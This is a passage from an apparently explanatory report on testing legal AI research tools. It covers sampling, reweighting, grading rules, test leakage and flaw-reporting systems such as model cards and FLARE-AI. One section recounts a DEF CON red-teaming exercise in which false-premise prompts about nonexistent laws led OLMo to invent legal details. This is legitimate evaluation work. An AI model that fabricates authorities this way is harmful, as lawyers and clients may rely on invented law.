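The questions have to be independent. Fifty-nine rewordings of ten situations are worth little more than ten questions. Counting citations instead of questions doesn't help, because the citations in one answer come from the same search on the same topic and may all be wrong together. Claude Opus 4.8 cited 8.6 authorities per answer on Legal Research Bench, so 59 answers would contain about 500 citations. Treating those as 500 independent tests would give a misleadingly low upper bound on the error rate of 3/500, or 0.6%.

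Bounds for each stratum are expensive. The table below uses Drozdov and colleagues' four attorney-hours per question and the two hourly rates Yang and colleagues assigned to their graders' time: $125 for lawyers recruited through a data company and $1,000 for lawyers at large firms.

| Bound in each stratum | Questions per stratum | Questions in six strata | Attorney-hours | Cost at $125 | Cost at $1,000 |
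|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 354 | 1,416 | $177,000 | $1.4 million |
| 1% | 299 | 1,794 | 7,176 | $897,000 | $7.2 million |

Even this doesn't quite give 95% confidence that all six bounds hold at once. The firm would need 94 questions per stratum, or 564 in total, to reach that confidence while keeping each bound at 5%.

A small firm can't spend 1,416 hours on this, but it can check for invented citations without an answer key by looking up the cases. At 8.6 citations per answer and a minute per citation, checking the answers to 299 questions drawn in proportion to the firm's real work would take about 43 hours. If the check found no failures, it would give a 1% upper bound on the share of answers with invented citations across the firm's work as a whole, but a much weaker bound for each stratum.

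Questions about missing or overruled cases take the most time because they need an answer key. Twenty per stratum would make 120 questions and take 480 hours, or less if the firm starts from its own old research memos. With 20 questions, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 22 points. That is precise enough to tell a stratum where the model nearly always succeeds from one where it fails half the time, which may be all the firm needs to decide where to allow the model.

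### Reweighting the results

If the firm tests equal numbers of questions from each stratum, the plain average gives every stratum the same weight, which is unlikely to match the firm's work. The firm can correct for this by multiplying each stratum's success rate by its share of the firm's work and adding the results. The same calculation can adjust a published score if the evaluator reports results by stratum.

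Here is an invented example with three strata:

| Stratum | Success rate | Share of the test | Share of the firm's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled law | 95% | 80% | 20% |
| Recently changed law | 70% | 15% | 50% |
| Conflicting authorities | 40% | 5% | 30% |

The test's average is 0.80 × 95 + 0.15 × 70 + 0.05 × 40 = 88.5%. With the firm's weights, it is 0.20 × 95 + 0.50 × 70 + 0.30 × 40 = 66%. The model's answers are the same in both cases, but a firm that expected about one failure in nine would get about one in three.

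The 66% also has a margin of error, about 7 points either way with 59 questions in each stratum. The firm could cut this to about 6 points with the same 177 questions by asking fewer about settled law and more in the other two strata, which have more weight and less predictable results.

Reweighting can also change which model looks best. On the Legal Research Bench leaderboard that Drozdov and colleagues describe, Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55.8% of all questions in November 2026 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 48.1%. For a firm whose work is 70% family law and 30% criminal law, Gemini would score about 50% and Claude about 24%. For a firm with 70% health law and 30% administrative law, Claude would lead 77% to 69%. Claude's lead in health law is shaky because it comes from three questions out of 30, but the family law firm has a fairly clear reason to prefer Gemini.

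None of this works for a stratum with no questions in the test.

### Turning grades into a score

Suppose two models each answer five questions, and each question has ten criteria. The first model misses one criterion in every answer. The second gives four perfect answers and meets only half the criteria in the fifth. Both have a mean criterion score of 90%, but the all-pass rate, the share of answers that meet every criterion, is 0% for the first model and 80% for the second.

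All-pass rates fall quickly as criteria are added. If a model meets each criterion 85% of the time, and the criteria are independent, it meets all twenty 3.9% of the time (0.85²⁰). To pass half of the questions with twenty criteria, it would need to meet each criterion 96.6% of the time.

The criteria in a real task aren't independent. A model may meet all of them on an easy question, but if it starts from the wrong statute, it will miss every criterion that follows from that statute. Several criteria can depend on one discovery. LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes a sample task about a $458 million company sale, with 57 criteria covering nine legal issues. If a model had an independent 85% chance of meeting each criterion, it would complete this task about once in 10,000 tries. If it instead had an independent 85% chance of spotting each issue, and met every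 criterion for the issues it spotted, it would complete the task 23% of the time.

Legal Research Bench shows the same effect. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the available points. It passed 42.9% of the questions, compared with the roughly 23% expected if the criteria, about nine per question, were independent.

Longer lists of criteria still lower the score. In the tests by Drozdov and colleagues, models passed 41.8% of questions with six or fewer criteria and 15.2% of those with thirteen or more. Some of the questions with more criteria were surely harder, but a firm can also lower the score by adding minor points to the list. The list should include only points whose absence a lawyer would correct before using the work.

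All-pass grading is too strict when a lawyer will review the answer and can add what's missing in a few minutes. On the Virginia trailer question, Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight authorities, all valid, but missed one criterion, while Kimi K2.6 met every criterion but cited nothing. Both answers failed, although a reviewing lawyer could finish the first quickly and would have to find authority for every point in the second.

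All-pass grading makes more sense when nobody who relies on the answer later will notice that an item is missing. Across all models, 41% of the failures on Legal Research Bench involved a criterion the attorneys had weighted most heavily, such as the central legal conclusion.

Some errors are serious enough to need their own scoring rule. BigLaw Bench subtracts points for faults such as hallucinations, then divides the result by the positive points available. If a model earns 18 of 20 points on a task but loses 3 for an invented case, it scores 75%, which beats the 70% for an incomplete answer that earns 14 points with nothing invented. That ranking is wrong for a firm that could face sanctions over the invented case. The firm can fix this by giving zero to any answer with a material hallucination. A hallucination is material if it would change the advice or if the firm would have to correct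 it once it reached a court, so a misspelled name wouldn't count.

The zero rule penalizes long answers, which contain more statements that could be false. In tests by Magesh and colleagues, Westlaw's tool averaged 350 words per answer and Lexis+ AI averaged 219, which probably explains part of Westlaw's higher hallucination rate. The penalty is partly justified, since longer answers also take longer to check.

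The firm should look at the worst stratum as well as the average, but interpret it cautiously. If a model's true success rate were 80% in all six strata, and the firm asked 20 questions in each, the lowest result would typically be a little under 70% by chance alone. A bad result in one stratum is therefore a reason to write more questions for it before drawing conclusions.

For the Ohio firm, the most useful report would give, for each stratum, the percentage of answers that contain a material hallucination and the percentage that omit the controlling authority. The firm can then use the mean criterion score to estimate how much work the model saves. It should also decide what results it will accept before it sees any, because otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever its favorite tool achieved.

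### Two examples built by vendors

Two companies that sell legal AI have described how they test it, and a firm can borrow from both. Each company benefits from a test that makes its own product look good.

Thomson Reuters built CoCoBench to evaluate its CoCounsel product. According to *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard* (Alexander, 2026), the benchmark has hundreds of tasks written by attorneys, including a fixed core for tracking progress. Each task has a request in a practitioner's words, supporting documents and an ideal response. More than 100 legal experts contributed, and the project took over 15,000 hours, including the engineers' time.

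The part of CoCoBench most worth copying is how it handles citations. The evaluators review the final document and the record of what the system cited, where it found it and whether the source supports the claim. Alexander explains that they separate fabricated authorities from claims with no citation, bad reasoning and real sources that don't support the point. They also grade misattributions by severity. Citing a passage that partly supports a reasonable inference is less serious than citing one case for a claim that a different case supports. Attorneys then judge the work for correctness, completeness, readability and overall fitness for use.

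Alexander also writes that systems built for general benchmarks often do poorly at real legal work, and that realistic evaluation changes how systems rank. That may be true, but neither post includes a score for any rival product.

Harvey's framework is more about how to present and interpret tests than how to write one. Pereyra (2025), in *A Framework for Domain-Specific Evaluations*, divides the work into four parts:

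- insights, the scores for particular tasks at a particular time
- research, meaning new benchmarks for what models do very well and very badly
- approaches, such as how to involve lawyers, use client feedback and turn expert review into automatic grading
- context, or plain explanations of what the scores do and don't tell people

Pereyra warns that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim for it (Goodhart's law). He also acknowledges that three benchmarks of real-world work ranked different models first, with top scores of 70%, 47% and 89%. Pereyra concludes that a busy associate can't use any of them to decide which model to use, and then suggests that the associate use Harvey. The post offers no test result to support that suggestion.

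CoCoBench is the better guide to grading a research answer, but Harvey has made part of its later Legal Agent Benchmark public, so outsiders can read and run those tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) describes a rerun on Harvey's private tasks and lists how it departs from Harvey's setup, including the rule for matching file names. A buyer should trust a vendor's method more when other people can try it.

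### How the test can go wrong

The questions can leak. Guha and colleagues point to benchmarks that became unusable after someone posted the data online and developers collected it for training. A law firm's questions are less exposed, but if they come from old memos and the product can search the firm's files, the model may find the memo that contains the answer. Someone has to remove those memos from the index before the test.

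A subtler leak happens when the firm tries ten sets of instructions on the same questions and keeps the best. Part of that set's lead will be luck. The firm should use some questions to compare instructions and keep the rest unused until the final test. It will also need new questions from time to time, and Alexander and Nodler (2025) list dataset rotation among the methods Thomson Reuters uses.

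Answer keys go out of date, and a model whose answers reflect a new ruling can then score lower than one whose answers don't. The problem will be worst in the stratum for recently changed law, and questions will also have to move out of it as the law settles.

The questions may be too easy, or may not require research. The Ohio firm could check by running the same model with its search tools switched off. On Legal Research Bench, this cut Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate from 42.9% to 8.7%, and every model with tools beat every model without them. If the firm's model does almost as well without search, the test is mostly measuring what the model learned in training. The firm could still use the test to check whether answers are correct, but a high score wouldn't show that the model can find a case that wasn't in its training data.

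The most common gap in published tests is probably that no lawyer works with the product. Guha and colleagues note that evaluators can test a model, a whole product, or a person working with the product. Artificial Lawyer reports that the 2025 Vals study compared lawyers who worked without AI with products that each got a single prompt. No lawyer reviewed the products' answers or asked a follow-up question, but lawyers at the Ohio firm would do both.

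Suppose the tool makes a serious error in 20% of its answers, and an associate working alone does so in 8%. On these numbers the tool looks much worse. But if the reviewing partner catches three-quarters of the tool's errors, only 5% of the finished memos will have one. If the partner catches half, 10% will. The tool produces fewer bad memos than the unaided associate only if the partner catches more than 60% of its errors. (A fair comparison would also count the associate's errors that the partner catches.)

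The share of the tool's errors that get caught could easily be low. Drozdov and colleagues warn that fluent, well-organized answers can seem authoritative even when the main conclusion is wrong. To measure the tool's effect, the firm can have each associate research half the questions alone and half with the tool, swapping the halves between associates so that each question is researched both ways. All the memos then go through the usual review, and graders who don't know which ones involved the tool count the remaining errors. The firm can then compare errors and hours with and without the tool.

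An easier check is to plant known errors, such as an overruled case, in otherwise good answers and count how many the partners find. The firm should tell them beforehand that some answers contain planted errors, and make sure none of those answers reaches a client. People who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than they do in their normal work, so the firm should treat the result as the highest catch rate it can expect.

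## Documenting untested uses and finding failures after release

Suppose the Ohio firm runs its test and finds that the model leaves out the controlling case in 30% of its answers on recently changed law. The firm can stop using the model for those questions, but other firms are probably asking similar ones and would benefit if the developer fixed the problem or at least mentioned it in the model card. Whether the Ohio firm can report the result as a flaw may depend on what the developer has written about the model's purpose.

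### When a failure counts as a flaw

Software companies have long had a process for handling security vulnerabilities, in which a researcher who finds one tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the problem, and then publishes. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed a similar process for AI. It can't work in exactly the same way, because people expect a machine learning model to make some mistakes. A spam filter that misses one email is working normally, so a report about that email is of little use.

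Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behavior that falls outside the intent and scope the developer has set for the model. Intent is the developer's stated purpose for the model, including its intended uses, users and performance. Scope is the boundary of that purpose, including known limitations and things the model isn't designed to do. In one of their examples, the vendor of a malware detector commits to missing no more than 10% of malicious files in any large customer's data. A customer can report a flaw after finding that the detector misses 20%, but not after finding a single missed file.

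The haiku card states a 99% success rate, so one bad poem isn't a flaw either. Five failures on 100 randomly chosen subjects would be much better evidence of a flaw, since a model with a true rate of 99% would do that badly only about three times in 1,000. But if the same model invented 100 precedents in a row, that wouldn't count as a flaw under this definition, because the developer never claimed that the model could do legal research.

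In *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards*, McGregor and colleagues apply this reasoning to language models in general. Developers' cards list a model's properties without stating its intent and scope, so by this definition language models "cannot be flawed". The use exists only in the user's mind. The models still fail and people still get hurt, but nobody can report a flaw by showing that the model fell short of what its developer promised.

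### Legal advice at DEF CON

In August 2024, hackers at the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas tried out flaw reporting on OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). People from Ai2 and the UL Research Institutes acted as the vendor and paid for reports that justified changing OLMo's model card. McGregor and colleagues report in *To Err is AI* that 495 participants prepared 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 in prizes.

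The organizers made the card easy to contradict by describing OLMo as supporting all common uses of language models and leaving out many details for participants to find. This was unusual for Ai2, whose own card for one OLMo model describes the model as a research artifact and not a consumer product. So the event shows how people can use a stated purpose to report failures, but it isn't evidence that Ai2 normally promises too much.

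AI Village, which hosted the event, suggested in its guide *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* that participants pick a use, such as medical advice or planning a scuba dive, and measure where the model was safe. It also suggested looking for groups of people whom no benchmark covered, such as the Māori. Under AI Village's judging *Rubric*, participants were to aim for behavior well outside the published evaluations, and they needed stronger evidence to dispute an existing result.

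AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* set the reward at $50 for a single prompt that produced a violation of the model card and $500 for evidence that the card needed changing.

Most of the reports concerned content filtering, but Colin Shea-Blymyer, a policy researcher, looked at legal advice. In *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, published by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, he explains that OLMo's model card didn't mention whether the model was suitable for legal advice. He remembered that ChatGPT had made up law when a lawyer used it for legal research, and thought he could get OLMo to do the same.

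He first asked OLMo to agree with common misconceptions about the law. It often did, but he had to read every answer closely to be sure. Answers about laws that don't exist were easier to grade, because any summary of such a law had to be invented. In one prompt, he posed as a lawyer with a case about food trucks and asked for a summary of Nevada's "AI Sanitation Bill". OLMo gave the imaginary bill a number and described what it would do.

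Shea-Blymyer submitted eight such prompts, with statistics on how often each one worked. The judges asked for 20, so he wrote 12 more and won the prize for the best single submission. Many of his prompts contained a false premise, so the results don't give an error rate for ordinary legal questions. But the organizers had claimed support for all common uses, and 20 prompts were enough to show that this claim was too broad.

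The two accounts differ on how the card changed. McGregor and colleagues say the new version explicitly disclaims legal advice, while Shea-Blymyer describes a warning that the model may accidentally give professional advice and isn't meant to replace qualified professionals. Members of the public may take both to mean the same thing, but a lawyer could read the second and continue using the model for legal work because they are a qualified professional.

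Ai2 had already published a similar warning in its *Responsible use guidelines*, which state that its tools "are not intended to, and cannot, replace advice provided by qualified professionals". McGregor and colleagues note that the participants hadn't received the documentation that ruled out legal advice. Anyone who reads only a model's card doesn't see that documentation either.

### Listing forbidden uses or supported ones

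The panel was denylisting when it added legal advice to the card's exclusions. Denylisting allows every use except those the developer forbids. The alternative is allowlisting, where the developer lists the supported uses and users assume that no others are supported.

| | List of forbidden uses | List of supported uses |
|---|---|---|
| What a user learns about a use on the list | The developer advises against it | The developer stands behind it, ideally with test results |
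| What a user learns about any other use | Nothing, since it may be safe or nobody may have looked | The developer doesn't vouch for it |
| Cost to the developer | A sentence, often written after something has gone wrong | Evidence for each use, and experts who can judge complaints about it |

A list of supported uses would have helped the lawyer who trusted the haiku score, because its only entry would have been "writing haiku." A list of forbidden uses would have helped only if the developer had anticipated legal research, or if an earlier lawyer had already got into trouble using the model for it.

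Developers of narrow tools seem comfortable listing the uses they support. Ai2's card for WildGuard, a moderation model, says it is intended for classifying harmful content and detecting refusals. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends using the models to classify content against a written policy and advises against using them to chat with the public. OpenAI tested them in chat settings anyway, because the models are open and people could use them that way. This was sensible, since listing supported uses doesn't stop people from trying others.

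For a general-purpose model, the list would take a lot of work to produce. By the earlier calculation, showing that a model fails on no more than 5% of one kind of legal question takes at least 59 questions, or about 236 attorney-hours. Most other uses would take less work to test, but there are thousands of them. The developer would also need people who could judge reports about each supported use. McGregor and colleagues had legal experts available at DEF CON, and they suggest that an organization without such experts should consider prohibiting the use.

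Companies also have a commercial reason to resist, because they sell these models on the promise that the models can do almost anything, and a short list of supported uses would weaken that pitch. Users could also lose out if they took the list too seriously, like the lawyer in the earlier example who refused to use ChatGPT for research in 2025.

McGregor and colleagues think the best solution is probably a combination of the two lists. *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards* suggests choosing which uses to document first by how likely people are to try them, and how likely and severe the harm would be. Legal research would come high on any such list. A developer that isn't ready either to support it or to forbid it could still write something like this:

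> People use this model for legal research, to find and cite US cases. We have tested it on drafting documents from client files, without a case-law search. We have not tested whether it finds the controlling case or detects that a court has overruled one, so both need checking before anyone relies on an answer.

This takes the developer a few minutes and requires no new tests. A lawyer would learn which parts of the work to check, which isn't clear from a plain "not for legal advice" warning.

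### Do disclaimers change behavior?

McGregor and colleagues write that the change to OLMo's card "substantially reduces the likelihood" that responsible users will repeat the harm of filing invented cases, but they didn't measure this. The claim is nearly true by definition for people who read the card and follow it, but the lawyers who have filed invented cases may not be among them. Many people also use a model through another company's product and may never see its card.

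In the experiment described earlier, downloads rose after researchers added detailed cards to models that had little or no documentation. This is some evidence that documentation affects behavior, but attracting users is very different from stopping them from using a model for the wrong task. Counting court filings with invented cases can't show whether documentation prevents such misuse either, because the use of AI is growing too. A developer could test this directly by showing a warning on a random half of legal questions and comparing how often users open the cited cases.

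A disclaimer changes which flaws people can report, so a developer can use one to reduce its number of recognized flaws without improving the model. After the panel excluded legal advice, OLMo would presumably have described the same imaginary bill in the same way, but a report about it would have been out of scope.

Sometimes this is reasonable. Cattell and colleagues see scope mainly as a place to list known problems that the vendor can't or won't fix in the next year, and users benefit from knowing about them. But a company that receives many complaints about a popular use could be tempted to dismiss them with one sentence declaring that use out of scope. To guard against this, Cattell and colleagues want an independent panel to hear appeals, including on reports about common uses that fall outside the stated purpose.

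### EvalCards

Two recent projects with similar names try to improve how developers report their tests. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on problems in evaluation reporting and introduces a short standard form. The form records the kinds of input and output that a developer tested, the languages, the benchmark and metric behind each score, and how the evaluator prompted the model. It also has space for safety tests and outside risk assessments.

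The researchers tried to fill in the form for three models from public documents:

- For Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, the developer reported training on 119 languages but didn't clearly identify which ones it had tested. The researchers had to work this out from the benchmarks, and counted 63.
- For Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, they found 13 benchmark scores and couldn't establish the metric for any of them.
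- For OLMo 2, they found a single safety score of 80.6, averaged over six datasets with no breakdown. They also found no process for reporting flaws, although this was the successor to the model at DEF CON.

An EvalCard would make such gaps easier to see, but only for tests that the developer ran. The haiku model's card would have one row under capabilities, with the benchmark, metric and prompt filled in. It would look complete, and nothing on it would show that legal research had not been tested. Dhar and colleagues call the format preliminary and say they have not yet established whether it is useful in practice.

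### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that collects published results from many sources. By June 2026 it held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For each result, it shows whether the evaluator reported the main settings needed to repeat the test, who reported the score, and whether other reports agree. It also shows how thoroughly the benchmark's creators and users have documented it.

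About 96.5% of the model scores in the database lacked at least one of those settings, such as the limit on answer length. Independent checks were rare, and for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, all the results came from one party. Where several organizations had reported comparable results, the scores in 94 of 181 groups differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. For instance, GPT-5's published scores on the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

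The median benchmark had only three of the 28 documentation fields that the system looks for (10.7%), but this probably makes benchmarks seem worse documented than they are. Much of the information comes from another project's automatically generated descriptions, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks with scores for GPT-5, documentation was 93% complete for those with a description and 11% for the others. The median therefore mostly reflects whether someone has generated a description for this database, and a benchmark's original paper may contain much more.

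Reuel and colleagues warn that completeness measures the adequacy of the documentation, "not the rigor of the underlying evaluation". They worry that developers will present a high completeness score as proof of good testing. For example, the haiku benchmark would still contain only haiku even if its creators honestly filled in all 28 fields, including its purpose, scoring rule and limitations.

The system also doesn't show whether a score is high enough, because that depends on the use and the jurisdiction. A lawyer could use the system to find out whether anyone has confirmed a developer's score on a legal benchmark. A missing score is harder to interpret, since it may mean that nobody ran the test or only that nobody added the result to the database.

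### Reporting a failure with FLARE-AI

To report its missed cases, the Ohio firm would first have to find the right form. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. The forms for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI covered security vulnerabilities or safety incidents, and a missed Ohio precedent isn't clearly either one.

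Most forms asked for a model's name but had no specific field for its version or the product the person had used it through. Developers told the researchers that they need those details to fix a problem. The details would be essential in the Ohio firm's report, because the fault may be in the search tool or the legal database rather than the model.

FLARE-AI is a single form that can replace many of these. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the problem has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it with bad intent, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which people must report elsewhere. The answers determine which questions come next. The form has six required fields and up to 30 in total. The software then produces a standard report, which the person filling in the form can download or send to several developers, incident databases and security agencies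 at once.

Longpre and colleagues also define a flaw more broadly than the 2024 definition did, including behavior that allows the violation of "an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The Ohio firm could therefore report invented cases even if the developer had never mentioned legal research. It would have to argue that the developer had implicitly committed to preventing them, and the developer could disagree. A written statement of purpose would still make the argument much shorter.

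Security researchers tried early versions of the form with real flaws they had found, and their feedback led to several improvements. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. No one could calculate a failure rate from the reports, because they come only from people who noticed a problem and reported it, which excludes an associate who doesn't realize that the controlling case is missing.

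A good report can remain useful after the developer has fixed the problem. Cattell and colleagues recommend that developers keep the examples and rerun them on later versions, because a problem fixed in one version can return in the next. Shea-Blymyer's prompts would suit this well. For example, Nevada has no AI Sanitation Bill, so the correct answer to a question about it will stay the same unless the state passes one.

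### Watching for new uses

Developers can also look for untested uses in their usage records, before anyone complains. Cattell and colleagues propose a "common use" clause for model cards. The developer would set a threshold, such as a share of users or a number of deployments, and review usage every few months. Any use above the threshold would come into scope, even if the developer hadn't planned for it, and people could then report flaws in it.

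Such reviews could catch some changes early. The 108-fold growth since February in legal users of OpenAI's Codex, for example, would have been a good reason to commission a legal test. But with a threshold of 5% of users, ten million of a product's billion users could be using it for legal research without bringing that use into scope. A lower threshold for high-stakes uses would better fit McGregor and colleagues' advice to consider both how common a use is and how much harm it could do.

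Privacy limits what such reviews can find. To learn what people use a model for, a person or a program has to examine their conversations, and a lawyer's conversations may contain a client's secrets. Published usage data misses much of law firms' work for similar reasons. Open models may have no central record of use at all, since someone who runs OLMo on their own computer doesn't send their questions to Ai2.

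A developer can protect users' privacy by having a program sort conversations into categories and publishing totals only for large groups, but new uses start small. If the minimum group size were 1,000 users, the first 300 lawyers to try a model for some new purpose would be counted only under a broader category such as "writing documents".

Usage records also show what people asked for but not whether the answers were right. A lawyer who receives five precedents and types "thanks" leaves the same record whether or not the cases exist. Law firms could supply some of this missing information without revealing anything about their clients. The Ohio firm, for example, could tell the developer that its associates asked 200 non-compete questions last quarter and that 30 of the answers left out the controlling case.
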